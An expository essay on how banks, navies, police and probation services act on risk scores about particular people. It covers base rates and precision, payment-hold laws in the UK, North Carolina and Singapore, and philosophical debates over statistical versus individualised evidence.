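# Acting on forecasts of what particular people will do

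## How a forecast about a person becomes an action

Police forces, probation services, navies and banks increasingly act on forecasts about particular people. A model estimates how likely someone is to commit an offence, or how likely a ship is to be smuggling, and staff or software then watch, delay, search or detain the person or ship based on the estimate. The *subject* of a forecast is the person, or the ship and its crew, that the forecast is about. A *risk score* is the number or grade the model produces. An *intervention* is anything done to a subject because of a forecast, from closer watching to the use of force.

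Many of these models are simple. *New Technology, Old Injustice* (Ferris and Lyall, 2025) brings together research on police and justice systems in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain for the civil liberties organisation Statewatch. It reports that most such tools in Europe use classic statistical methods, without artificial intelligence. Some do little more than add up points. Authorities still use them to single out one subject among thousands, based on a calculation of what that subject will do or may already be doing unseen.

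Organisations that act on forecasts follow much the same steps. They gather data on many subjects, and a model turns each subject's data into a risk score. They have already chosen a *threshold*, the score at which the system recommends an intervention, and subjects above it appear on a list or a screen. A member of staff accepts the recommendation, rejects it or asks for more information, though software may decide alone when there is no time for a person to review it. After any intervention, someone records the outcome, such as whether a boarding party found cocaine in a ship's hold or whether a released prisoner came back before a court. The organisation can then use these outcomes to judge the model and build the next version.

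Calculation alone cannot settle where to set the threshold for acting, because lowering it catches more offenders but also troubles more innocent people.

### Payments

Banks go through these steps fastest. Many banks in Britain buy a risk score from Mastercard, whose Consumer Fraud Risk service looks for authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks an account holder into sending money. Because the real account holder makes the payment, checking the sender's identity doesn't reveal the fraud, so the model also needs information about the destination. According to Finextra's *Mastercard AI tool helps UK banks take on real-time payment scams*, its inputs include account names, the value of the payment, the history of payer and payee, and the payee's links to accounts associated with scams. Mastercard says the sender's bank receives the score in real time, before the money leaves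 the account. The bank can then let the payment through or stop it, and UK rules also allow it to delay a payment it suspects.

In its 2025 announcement *Prevent, protect and recover*, Mastercard reports that 15 banks use the service and that together they handle 90 per cent of UK account-to-account payments. It credits the service with a key role in a 20 per cent fall in the number of these frauds in 2024. But Mastercard sells the service, and banks gained another reason to stop doubtful payments in October 2024, when a UK regulator began requiring them to reimburse most victims. The fall in fraud also doesn't show how many legitimate payments the banks held up.

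An invented example shows why that number matters. Suppose that customers make 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The *base rate*, the share of the whole population for whom the outcome occurs, is then 0.1 per cent. A model catches 80 per cent of the fraud and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 |
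| Not flagged | 200 | 989,010 | 989,210 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The 9,990 genuine payments in the top row are *false positives*, meaning subjects the model flags although the forecast outcome is absent or would not have occurred. The 200 frauds that went through are *missed cases*. *Precision* is the share of flagged subjects for whom the forecast outcome is real, here 800 out of 10,790, or 7.4 per cent. If the bank holds every flagged payment, about 25 of every 27 customers it stops were paying someone genuine.

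This seems odd for a model that catches four frauds in five and errs on only one genuine payment in a hundred. The explanation lies in the base rate. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of real cases that the model catches and *f* for the share of the rest that it wrongly flags. Then

precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, because even a small fraction of a huge innocent group is a large number. If fraud were ten times as common, with the same model and error rates, precision would rise from 7.4 to about 45 per cent. So a model's precision in one population does not carry over to another where the outcome is rarer. Overall accuracy is an even poorer guide. The model in the example handles 99.0 per cent of payments correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9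 per cent of them.

### Ships

At sea the subjects are fewer and the staff have more time. The United Kingdom runs the Nordic Warden system for the Joint Expeditionary Force, a group of ten northern European countries, to protect cables and other seabed infrastructure. In a trial that began on 3 June 2024 and lasted about four weeks, participating countries sent ships and aircraft to monitor "Vessels of Interest". The Joint Expeditionary Force's *NORDIC WARDEN enhances protection of critical undersea infrastructure* (2024) defines these as vessels whose past and present behaviour warrants investigation. The force activated the system again around the turn of the year, after Estlink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia, was damaged on Christmas Day.

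The UK Government's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system to track threats* describes software that calculates the risk posed by each vessel entering one of 22 areas of interest, which include parts of the English Channel, the North Sea and the Baltic. The software uses several kinds of data, including the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio signal by which ships broadcast their position. Operators have also registered particular ships of Russia's "shadow fleet", which it uses to evade sanctions, to watch them closely on approach. A ship can therefore attract attention for the fleet it belongs to as well as for how it is moving. If the software finds a potential risk, the system tracks the ship in real time and warns the member countries and NATO allies. The government did not state in its announcement what score triggers a warning, or how many ships the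 trials had flagged without good reason.

*From Awareness to Action*, by Windward, a company that sells vessel scoring to maritime authorities, describes a smuggling model that was trained on a database of past maritime crimes and rates every vessel in the global fleet daily. Some of its indicators concern behaviour, such as switching off AIS ("going dark"), loitering, leaving the expected course or visiting a port for the first time. Others concern identity, such as repeated changes of identity, invalid identification numbers or owners hidden behind opaque companies. The model compares each ship with what is normal for its class and the season, and rates it as low, moderate or high risk. Of the 5,488 vessels that reported the United States as their destination on 11 August 2025, the model rated 98, or 1.8 per cent, as moderate or high risk.

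Almost all of these signs also have innocent causes. On 14 July 2025, for example, Windward's software raised an alert because 25 vessels with a smuggling risk were drifting in American waters, where it expected 10. The company's analysis linked the increase to new tariffs and slow ports, which left ships waiting for a berth or new instructions. Windward still treated the congestion as an opening for smugglers, which it may have been, but drifting was weak evidence against any one ship. Ships can also come under suspicion by association. Windward made three ships new priorities for inspection because they had met ships flagged for smuggling off Venezuela, although the model had not flagged the three themselves.

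A single past case can supply the pattern to search for. After the Nigerian Navy intercepted the *Sweet Miri* in March 2024 with about two million litres of suspected stolen oil, Windward searched for other tankers that had called at the same port, stopped broadcasting their positions, and stayed in or returned to Nigerian waters. It found two, both already under American sanctions.

Windward also publishes its successes. Its *From Signal to Seizure* credits thirteen months of behavioural data with exposing the *Oceanic Tug*, on which Panamanian authorities found 13.5 tonnes of cocaine in November 2025. Windward says it flagged the *Raider* within two weeks after the ship returned from four years of inactivity with a new identification number and a provisional flag. French forces seized 4.87 tonnes aboard in January 2026. Windward had rated the *Arconian* a moderate risk four months before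 Spain's Civil Guard stopped the ship in May 2026 with at least 30 tonnes.

These large seizures make it plausible that the model picks up something real, but they do not show its precision, which also depends on the number of failed searches. The same seizures would mean a precision of 5 per cent if each came with nineteen boardings that found nothing, and 100 per cent if no boarding failed. Missed cases are even harder to count, since nobody searches most of the ships that the model rates as low risk.

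People still review such a list before anyone boards a ship. In INTERPOL's *High tech challenging security on the high seas*, an analyst in the international police organisation's maritime security unit says that queries based on known smuggling methods narrow thousands of ships to a handful. Staff then study those ships and develop leads for local or regional police.

### A police list

Ferris and Lyall use Amnesty International's definition of person-based predictive policing, which is the use of data to score how likely a person is to commit a crime or be the victim of one. Chicago's police once kept a well-known list of people scored this way. London's Metropolitan Police has run a similar list, called V100, since 2023 to find the men who do the most harm to women and girls.

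The Metropolitan Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment for VAWG 100 project* (2023) explains in unusual detail how the force ranks people suspected of violence against women and girls. Analysts take every adult named as a suspect in at least two crime reports of such violence, for offences on different dates in the past 365 days. Each alleged offence counts for the number of days in prison that sentencing guidelines give as the starting point for that crime. Every month, a computer adds up the days and ranks everyone by their total. When the force wrote the assessment, there were about 35,000 such suspects. The lower half had totals of 11 days or less, while those at the top had more than 10,000. An allegation counts in full even without a conviction, unless staff later remove it. The force states that the calculation involves no artificial intelligence.

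This sum measures the gravity of past accusations and contains no probabilities. The police make the forecast when they infer from it that those at the top will do the most harm if nobody intervenes. The force's stated aim is to "stop further offending before it takes place". Officers consider only the hundred highest-ranked names, so the score a man needs to enter the list depends on what victims and witnesses reported about everybody else that year.

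Officers then check the list for duplicates and data errors, write an intelligence profile of each new person, and exclude allegations that an investigation or a court has cleared the suspect of. In one exercise they found a man who was on the list for a murder that police had since charged someone else with. A meeting then chooses tactics for an average of about fifteen men at a time and assigns each case to a local investigator. The men do not learn that they are on the list.

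The Metropolitan Police's *Met cuts harm against women by London's most dangerous men* reports that by June 2026 the force was running almost 60,000 people through the system every month. Officers may first arrest a listed man for something easier to prove, such as theft, and build the more serious case while he is in custody. They had also obtained 157 court orders restricting what listed men may do, and the number of convictions under the programme had passed 200. A conviction means a court has found a man guilty of a past crime, but it cannot confirm the forecast that he would have gone on to commit another.

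### Probation

Recidivism scoring starts after a conviction and estimates the probability that a person will reoffend. American courts use COMPAS, and prison and probation staff in England and Wales have used the Offender Assessment System (OASys) since 2001. Figures that Statewatch obtained and published in *UK: Over 1,300 people profiled daily* show 9,420 completed OASys assessments in a single week of January 2025 and more than seven million scores in the database. Statewatch says the scores inform decisions including bail, sentencing, the type of prison and access to rehabilitation programmes.

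Analysts at the Ministry of Justice built the models by following large samples of offenders for two years and looking for traits more common among those who reoffended. Some traits, such as age at conviction and criminal record, cannot change during a sentence. Staff enter the ones that can, such as housing, work, drug use and temper control, by answering questions in OASys. The models forecast *proven* reoffending, which means a new offence within two years that leads to a conviction or another formal sanction, so crimes that are never brought to justice do not count.

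The thresholds divide scores into bands, and the same label can mean very different probabilities on different scales. According to the March 2026 version of HMPPS's *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance 2020* (2020), which the prison and probation service writes for its own staff, the score for serious violent and sexual reoffending averages about 1.6 per cent across people under supervision in the community. "High" begins at 3 per cent and "very high" at 6.9 per cent. If the scores are right, about 93 of every 100 people at the bottom of the "very high" band will receive no sanction for a serious offence within two years. On the scale for violence of all kinds, most of it less grave, "very high" begins at 80 per cent, so an official who reads only the label could mistake a 6.9 per cent chance for an 80 per cent one.

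Under the guidance, the score is the first of four steps. Staff next weigh what might raise or lower the risk in the individual case, then consider how soon harm could occur, and finally assign a level that determines how closely they supervise the person. *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, a Ministry of Justice study by Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025), says that scores are never the only basis for a decision and that nobody can predict a serious violent offence with high certainty. But according to the guidance, staff who override the score in domestic abuse cases usually make the prediction less accurate.

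The ministry had planned to replace OASys in 2026 with a service called Assess Risks, Needs and Strengths (ARNS), but only part of ARNS has arrived. In October 2025 a small group of practitioners was testing it in four probation regions, and elements were to follow nationally from March 2026, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Administration of Justice* (2025). The UK Government's *Prisons and probation* lists one element, the sentence plan, as launched in April. Risk scoring stayed in OASys, and the ministry updated its predictors in March. In August 2026 the ministry was still awarding a contract, worth about £19.1 million, for the service that "will replace OASys", according to the procurement record in D3 Tenders' *Assess Risk, Needs & Strengths (ARNS) Project*.

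### From watching to force

The harm a mistake does to the subject depends on how much the intervention takes away and how much of that can be restored. From least to most harmful, the usual order is watching, delay, search, listing, detention and force. Individual cases can depart from this order. For example, a bank that freezes a family's only account for weeks does more damage than an officer who searches a cabin for an hour.

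Watching is the mildest way to act on a forecast. A ship that Nordic Warden tracks loses no time, and the tracking can end when the ship sails on. A delay does some harm immediately, and although a bank can release a held payment the same day, a house purchase may already have fallen through. A search is over within hours, but nobody can undo the intrusion, and boarding a ship also holds up its crew and cargo.

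Listing ranks as more severe than a search because it lasts and exposes the person to every other intervention, though it seems less severe on any single day. Other organisations may also see the information. The Metropolitan Police wanted to mark V100 names on the Police National Computer, then realised that at least one local authority could read the entry and might refuse a man housing because of it. The force therefore chose a wording that does not mention suspicion. It also sends names to Europol, the European Union's police agency, which keeps the data for a further three years if they match another country's intelligence.

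A court can compensate a person for time spent in detention but cannot give it back. A risk score is seldom the sole basis for detention. It contributes to a decision to refuse bail or delay release, so it is hard to measure how much of the blame belongs to the forecast. Ferris and Lyall list home raids and the use of force among the police actions that forecasts influence in Europe. Money can compensate for a broken door and some injuries from these actions, but not for a death.

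## Future acts, hidden present acts and predicted victims

Only some risk scores concern the future, although people who work with them call them all predictions. A recidivism score estimates whether someone will commit an offence that he has not yet chosen to commit. A smuggling flag is usually a guess about hidden cargo already aboard. A bank that holds a suspected scam payment is also guessing about a hidden act, whether a criminal has deceived the customer, but the customer is the predicted victim, so the bank isn't accusing her of anything.

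These differences affect what an authority can find out before it acts, and how the subject can answer.

### What a search can settle

If the police suspect that a ship is carrying cocaine, they can search it, though they may miss a few kilograms behind a hull plate, which are much harder to find than the 13.5 tonnes on the *Oceanic Tug*. But the cocaine is either on board or not, and each further check, such as bringing a dog or sending a diver under the hull, can move the estimate closer to 0 or 100 per cent. A risk score of 5 per cent mostly reflects how little the authorities know so far. The captain can also answer the suspicion by opening the hold.

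Nobody can do the same with a forecast of reoffending. Take a man at the bottom of the probation service's "very high" band for serious violence, with a 6.9 per cent chance of a proven offence within two years. A psychologist can interview him and staff can search his room, and what they learn may raise or lower the estimate. They cannot find the offence, because he has not committed it, and he may not know himself what he will do in eighteen months. Investigators can therefore learn all there is to find and still be far from certain. The man cannot disprove the forecast either, as he might disprove a suspicion about cargo by opening the hold. He can show that he has a job, a stable home or a place on a treatment course, but these facts can only change the estimate.

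Forecasts of future choices can be useful, and analysts can check them across thousands of people once the forecast period has passed. By then, though, staff have already decided how to treat each person. When a ship is suspected of carrying hidden cargo, authorities can often search it before they detain the crew.

Instead of relying on a forecast, police can also accuse someone of a past crime, as they do when they arrest a man on the V100 list for theft. A court can examine that accusation.

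### Attempts, preparation and conspiracy

Criminal law has long had offences for conduct that falls between intention and a completed crime. Lawyers call these offences *inchoate*, meaning unfinished. In England and Wales, under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person is guilty of an attempt if he intends to commit an offence and does something "more than merely preparatory" towards it. Courts have sometimes read this strictly. In *R v Campbell* (1991), police arrested a man carrying an imitation gun and a threatening note about a yard from the door of a post office. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted robbery because he had not yet gone in.

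Liability for conspiracy starts earlier, when people agree to commit a crime. Under the Criminal Law Act 1977, two people who agree to rob a post office are guilty even if they never go near it. Preparation by one person alone is often lawful, but Parliament has criminalised it for some serious crimes. The Terrorism Act 2006, for example, makes it an offence to prepare terrorist acts.

For each of these offences, prosecutors must prove something that already exists, such as an agreement or an act, and the intention behind it, but not that the robbery would have happened. Inchoate offences therefore fall between the hidden cargo and the future choice. Police can search for messages, weapons and plans, but intention is harder to establish than the presence of cargo, and people change their minds. The earlier in this sequence lawmakers place the crime, the more people courts will convict who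 would have abandoned the plan, and the closer the law comes to punishing people for a forecast.

Acting at the preparation stage is easier to defend when the intervention is mild and reversible. Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act lets officials order the removal of an account if they suspect someone is using it to prepare a scam. An assistant commissioner quoted in *Criminal cybercontent* (2026) said the legal threshold for such orders is lower for scams than for most other online crimes. Singapore has also made certain dealings in SIM cards criminal in themselves. In *Second Reading of the Law Enforcement and Other Matters Bill*, Teo (2024) defended that change by pointing to what prosecutors previously had to prove against irresponsible subscribers and middlemen. A conviction for such an offence is hard to undo, unlike the removal of an account.

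### A ship over a cable

Suppose a tanker slows down above a power cable in the Baltic and stays there for three hours, and Nordic Warden issues a warning. The ship may already have dragged its anchor across the cable, which engineers can check by testing the cable and inspecting the anchor. The crew may be mapping the seabed, or may have agreed with someone ashore to cause damage, in which case a boarding party might find survey equipment or messages. Or the master may drop anchor tonight if he receives an order that nobody has sent yet.

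A search helps much less here than it does with drugs. A ship can damage a cable with an ordinary anchor, so finding one aboard proves nothing, and finding no special equipment does little to clear the crew. Messages would be better evidence because they could reveal a conspiracy, but a master waiting for instructions may not have any. If he lowers the anchor and heads towards the cable, he has gone beyond preparation, and the navy may then have only minutes to respond.

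The warning therefore starts as a claim about the present. Once the obvious checks have found nothing, it becomes a forecast of what the crew will choose to do. Tracking suits this situation because it allows a quick response if the crew does something more definite. Boarding would need stronger grounds, even if the law of the sea permitted it.

### A customer who opens a mule account

A *money mule* lets criminals receive or move stolen money through his account. Suppose a student opens an account and the bank's model flags him as a likely mule. He may have already agreed to sell his login details to a gang, which could amount to a conspiracy. He may have no such plan yet but accept an offer next month. Or a gang may be deceiving him into believing that he has a job processing payments. The flagged student could therefore be a present offender, a future offender or a victim.

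On the first day the bank can check very little, because opening an account is lawful and ordinary, and any agreement with a gang is on the student's phone. Once money arrives, the bank can ask whether the sender has reported a scam and trace where the money went next. Data from other companies can help banks detect mule accounts earlier. Stop Scams UK is a membership body for companies that share data to fight fraud. Its report *What your membership delivered in 2025-26* (2026) says that telecoms data helped members identify more than 1,500 suspected mule accounts before the banks did, and puts the saving at over £5 million. The 1,500 figure counts suspected accounts, so it can't be used to tell how many were mules.

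Police in Singapore can restrict a suspected money mule's banking and phone services before he is charged. According to Singapore Police Force's *Police investigate 231 scammers and money mules in islandwide enforcement operation* (2026), the restrictions may apply to people who are under investigation for mule offences and whom the police assess to be at risk. They may also apply to people with a warning or a conviction. Officers investigated more than 2,900 suspected mules and scammers in the first half of 2026 and charged at least 470, according to Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The difference is not an error rate, because more charges may follow. A government bill described in Ministry of Home Affairs' *First reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026) would strengthen the restrictions further.

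A student who knowingly sold his account and a student who fell for a fake job need different treatment. A bank can stop both from moving stolen money, but it should not record the deceived student as a criminal. It cannot tell which student was deceived from the pattern of payments alone.

### The British rules on delaying a payment

British law has separate rules for payers who are predicted victims. Before late 2024, a bank that suspected a scam could warn its customer but generally had to carry out a valid order, as the barristers Evans and Patel explain in *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024). The Supreme Court had confirmed in *Philipp v Barclays* (2023) that an order is valid even if a fraudster tricked the customer into giving it. In most cases the money had to reach the payee's account by the end of the next business day,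 according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 impact assessment*.

HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), which came into force on 30 October 2024, created an exception for sterling payments within the United Kingdom that the payer has authorised and the payee did not initiate. The payer's bank may delay such a payment if it has established "reasonable grounds to suspect" that the order followed fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The bank may use the delay only to contact the payer or another relevant party and work out whether to make the payment.

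If a customer orders a payment on a Monday in an ordinary working week, the bank must have its grounds for delaying it by the end of Tuesday. By then it must also have told her that it is delaying the payment, why, and what it needs from her, unless another law forbids telling her. It must decide whether to make the payment as soon as it has the answer, and no later than the end of Friday, the fourth business day after the order. The bank is liable for any interest and charges the customer has to pay because of the delay, whether or not the payment goes through.

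The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, set out what it expects of banks in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (FG24/6, 2024). The guidance defines reasonable grounds as more than "mere speculation" but less than knowledge, with an "objective factual foundation". An unusual payment is a reason to ask questions but is not suspicious in itself, because many customers have good reasons for erratic spending. Banks may use the output of fraud-detection software but should also consider the circumstances of the particular payment. The FCA removed a list of risk factors from the draft after most of those who commented on the list asked for changes. Some of them worried that banks would delay any payment that matched an item.

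Evans and Patel had asked whether the draft regulations would let a bank suspect every cryptocurrency payment if 1 per cent of them follow fraud. The FCA's instruction to look at the individual transaction suggests that this would not be allowed, though the guidance gives no minimum probability. They also asked whether a bank could delay a payment by a customer it considers vulnerable while letting an identical payment by another customer through. Treating the two customers alike would ignore relevant evidence, but if the bank treats them differently, it could question the payments of a person who has fallen for one scam for years afterwards.

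A bank's liability for a justified delay is narrow. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, it includes a late-payment charge from a third party but not a missed investment opportunity. A bank may therefore lose far less by delaying a payment than by reimbursing a scam victim. Delaying without reasonable grounds is riskier because it would break the bank's agreement with the customer. Evans and Patel think the customer could then claim wider losses.

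A hold also casts suspicion on the payee. In an example from the barristers Evans and Patel, a bank wrongly treats a trader's account as suspicious, and he loses all his orders while the bank investigates. The regulations require the bank to notify only the payer, so the trader may learn of the problem from angry customers. Evans and Patel think he would find it very difficult to sue the payer's bank.

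The delay power does not apply if the bank suspects the payer of the fraud. If a money mule orders his bank to pass on stolen money, the bank must follow money-laundering law instead, usually without warning him. Staff may not know at first which rules apply. If a bank first treats a customer as a victim and later suspects that she is complicit, the FCA expects it to stop explaining its concerns to her.

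### Longer holds in North Carolina and Singapore

North Carolina's governor signed a law on 2 July 2026 that gives banks much more time, according to the North Carolina Governor's Office's *Governor Stein Takes Action on Four Bills* (2026). Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since 1 July 2025, gives the decision to the police. The main differences are these:

| | United Kingdom | North Carolina | Singapore |
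|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The payer's bank | The customer's bank | The police |
| Whom they can stop | Any payer, though larger businesses can agree to opt out | Customers who are 65 or older, or disabled | Any individual |
| What they can stop | A single payment | Payments, withdrawals and changes to owners or beneficiaries | Transfers, cash machines and credit |
| Longest period | Four business days | 30 business days, then up to 30 more | 30 days, renewable up to 180 |

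In North Carolina, the suspicion must be based on conduct that staff can observe or on information from law enforcement, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Newly Enacted North Carolina Law Seeks to Encourage Proactive Efforts*. Legislative staff at the North Carolina General Assembly summarised an earlier version of the bill as requiring "individualized information". This appears to make a hold based on a risk score alone hard to justify, although an alert can prompt an employee to look more closely. A fraud manager quoted by Williamson (2026), in *New Bank Laws Aim To Halt Scams*, described signs that staff notice, such as a customer whose manner has changed and whose companion seems to be coaching her.

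The bank must begin an internal review promptly and keep records for five years. It must end the hold early if it decides that exploitation is unlikely or a court orders the money released. Banks that act in good faith and with reasonable care are immune from liability, and they can show reasonable care by training their staff and adopting written procedures. British banks pay the customer's interest and charges even when their suspicion was reasonable, so North Carolina places more of the cost of an honest mistake on the customer. Nawrocki (2026) reported in *N.C. Banks Can Freeze Some Payments for 30 Days* that some residents worried on social media about being unable to pay their bills. Holds in Georgia and Idaho are half as long, at 15 business days with one extension of up to 15 more.

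The bank may contact someone the customer trusts, but that person can be the one exploiting the customer. A banker told Williamson that adult children were the most common perpetrators in a 2024 federal report on financial crimes against the elderly. The law therefore allows a bank not to contact anyone it suspects.

Singapore's police can issue a *restriction order* against a person if they reasonably believe that he will give money to a scammer and that the order is necessary to protect him. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) describes the order as a last resort after attempts to convince him have failed. The order goes by default to the seven main retail banks, and he must ask the police for access to his money for living expenses.

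The belief has two parts. Police can investigate whether the other party is a scammer, which is a question of fact, but whether this person will pay is a forecast of his choice. The minister, Sun (2025), told Parliament in *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*, and in her closing speech the same day, that officers consider whether he has paid before, still believes the story and is still in contact. This forecast is better supported than most forecasts of conduct because the person usually says openly that he intends to pay.

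The police have used the power less than they expected. Sun predicted five to ten orders a month, or between about 37 and 75 in the first seven and a half months. Police had issued 12 by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). They had lifted one early, two had run for the maximum period and nine were still in force. Police had approved requests from ten of the 12 people to withdraw money for daily expenses.

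The Singapore Police Force recorded 16,821 scam cases in the first half of 2026, and in about 81 per cent of reported scams the victims made the transfers themselves. Twelve orders cannot have had much effect on that total, and Sun had said that the law alone might not significantly reduce it. The police seem to have treated the orders as a last resort, since there have been so few. *Speech by Fadli Fawzi on Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* contrasts these orders with an older police power to freeze accounts, which has no maximum period.

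### When a customer insists on paying

A competent adult is normally free to give her money away or lose it on a foolish investment. Stopping her against her will, for her own good, is *paternalism*, and the usual objection is that the money and the decision are hers. About 90 per cent of respondents to Singapore's public consultation supported the restriction orders, but a minority objected on these grounds. One member of parliament, Hazel Poa, suggested letting people opt out.

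Defenders of the holds reply that a deceived person is not choosing what she thinks she is choosing. John Stuart Mill, who made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859), accepted a version of this argument. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, an officer may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. In a similar example from Sun, a 64-year-old woman sent about S$400,000 over two years to a man who said he worked on an oil rig and would come to marry her. She wanted to help a future husband, which the payments could not do.

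Mill added that if the bridge is only dangerous, and the man can understand a warning, the officer should warn him and let him decide. Banks are usually in the same position as that officer. In the invented payment model example, about 25 of every 27 flagged customers were paying someone genuine. Nobody had deceived those customers, so deception cannot justify overriding them, though the possibility of it can justify a short hold to find out and to pass on a warning. The British rules limit the power in this way.

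The harder case is a customer who has heard the warning and still wants to pay. She may still believe the scammer, or she may know something that the bank does not. If officials treat her disagreement as proof that she is deceived, she cannot persuade them otherwise. They can avoid this problem by checking the other party's identity, which is a matter of present fact. In Singapore, a person who appeals can submit proof that the other party is legitimate. Sun also promised that police would need "clear and incontrovertible evidence" of an offence when the alleged cheat is a friend or lover whom the person knows in real life. These are good tests, although the appeal goes to the Commissioner of Police and the order stays in force during the appeal.

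The other main reply is that a hold only postpones the decision. This is convincing for a four-day delay to a payment with no deadline, but less so for a house purchase. A British bank may also still refuse the payment after the hold if its terms allow. Customers can then try another bank, as some firms told the FCA, so the delay works mainly by giving staff time to persuade them.

The reply cannot justify North Carolina's sixty business days (about twelve weeks) or Singapore's 180 days. Periods that long need the argument from deception, which does not explain why they end when they do. A woman who still believes the scammer on day 181 is as deceived as she was on day 180. Sun answered that after the maximum period "the responsibility must lie with the individual", and had also said that the police lack the resources to protect someone indefinitely. The time limit is best understood as a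 compromise in which the state acts on its own view of the person's interests for six months and then lets the person decide, even if it still believes it is right.

Sun also argued that scams harm other people, since families support the victims and some ask the government for help. This argument does not depend on paternalism, but alone it would also justify stopping gamblers and reckless investors. It is stronger when it includes the fact that the criminals who receive the money can use it to deceive others.

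Another objection to North Carolina's law is that it singles out people by age and disability. It lets a bank block a competent 66-year-old's access to her money for weeks on a suspicion that would not let the bank use this power against her 60-year-old sister. Older victims tend to lose more. In Singapore they lost an average of S$42,347 in the first half of 2026, the most of any age group, but they made up only 14.4 per cent of victims, so a limit based on age leaves out most of the people who are scammed.

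Customers can avoid some of these conflicts by deciding in advance. Singapore's banks offer Money Lock, which lets a customer set aside money that nobody can transfer digitally, and North Carolina encourages banks to ask older customers to name a trusted contact. Letting customers opt out of holds in advance would also respect their choice, but scammers could coach victims to opt out. A bank could reduce that risk by delaying each opt-out by several weeks, during which it could still hold a suspicious payment.

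## Statistical evidence and suspicion of an individual

Legislative staff in North Carolina summarised the state's bank-hold bill as requiring "individualized information", drawing on a distinction that lawyers and philosophers have argued about for decades. *Statistical evidence* about a person shows only how often the outcome occurs among similar people. *Individualised suspicion* rests on facts about what this person has done or is doing. A bank that held a woman's payment because many customers her age fall for scams would have only statistical evidence. A cashier who hears a stranger on the phone telling the woman what to answer has a reason to suspect a scam in her case.

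This point matters because statistical evidence can be very strong and still seem the wrong basis for a decision about one person, as two imaginary trials show.

### The gatecrasher and the prison yard

The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described an imaginary trial in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). The organisers of a rodeo count 1,000 people in the seats but have sold only 499 tickets, and they kept no record of who paid. They sue one spectator, John, for the price of admission. English and American civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. The chance that John sneaked in is 50.1 per cent, so it seems he should lose. By the same reasoning, the organisers could win against everyone in the arena, including the 499 who paid.

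Raising the percentage doesn't remove the problem. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes a version in which only ten of a thousand spectators bought tickets. It still seems wrong to convict John of gatecrashing just because he was there.

The prison-yard case comes from the American law professor Charles Nesson (1979). Gardiner's *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence* uses a version in which 100 prisoners are exercising when 99 of them carry out a planned attack on a guard. Security footage shows one man standing against the wall and refusing to join in, but nobody can identify him. Each prisoner is therefore 99 per cent likely to be guilty. Writers who put a number on "beyond reasonable doubt" commonly choose 90 to 95 per cent, so the evidence seems more than sufficient against any of the prisoners. A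 court that accepted it could convict all 100 while knowing that one of them was innocent.

Real courts have also refused to decide cases on numbers like these. In 1941 a bus forced a motorist in Winthrop, Massachusetts, into a parked car and drove on. She sued the only company that ran a bus line on that street. The state's highest court rejected her claim in 1945, and one judge wrote that the "mathematical chances" perhaps favoured her but that this was "not enough". The philosopher Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, finds the decision remarkable because her evidence should have met the textbook standard of proof.

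Suppose that the Blue Bus Company owns 70 per cent of the buses in a town and that an unidentified bus injures someone. Courts will not usually hold the company liable on its market share alone, but they will if a witness who is right 70 per cent of the time says she saw one of its buses. The risk of a mistake is 30 per cent in both cases, so the objection to relying on market share must be about something other than probability.

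### What the statistics lack

Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that the missing element is a causal link. Gardiner describes three forms this link can take. The crime may cause the evidence, as when a thief leaves fingerprints. The evidence may point to a cause of the crime, such as a gambling debt. Or both may have a common cause, as when the same rage leads a man to insult a police officer and later attack a pedestrian. A bus's colour causes a witness to report that colour, but the company's market share has no causal connection with the accident.

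On Thomson's account, forecasts of future offences are at a disadvantage because an offence that has not happened cannot have produced evidence, such as fingerprints. The only evidence available is possible causes, such as a motive or a plan, or signs that share a cause with the offence.

Blome-Tillmann gives a counterexample in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*. Hannah is the first to climb the fence at a rodeo, and hundreds of people see her and follow. The organisers find that 700 of the 1,000 spectators did not pay, pick Hannah at random and sue her. Her climbing the fence caused the statistic they use against her, so the causal link exists. But the court knows only that she was present and that most of the crowd had not paid, which is what Cohen's court knew about John.

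Enoch and colleagues explain the difference with the idea of *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, and the court would not have blamed Blue Bus. The market share would have been 70 per cent whoever owned the bus, so a court that relied on it would have blamed Blue Bus anyway.

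Blome-Tillmann replies with the case of Sarah, who is walking to the pub to watch a match when she sees people climbing into the stadium and joins them. Security cameras photograph her inside, where 70 per cent of the crowd have no ticket. If she had not gatecrashed, she would have been in the pub and nobody would have sued her, so the court's belief is sensitive. Yet the evidence against her is no better than the evidence against John. Smith adds an opposite case, in which a witness sees a Blue Bus bus but holds a grudge and would have blamed the company whatever she saw. Her testimony is insensitive, but a court that has no hint of the grudge may reasonably accept it. In general, judges cannot check whether evidence is sensitive without first knowing whether the defendant did it.

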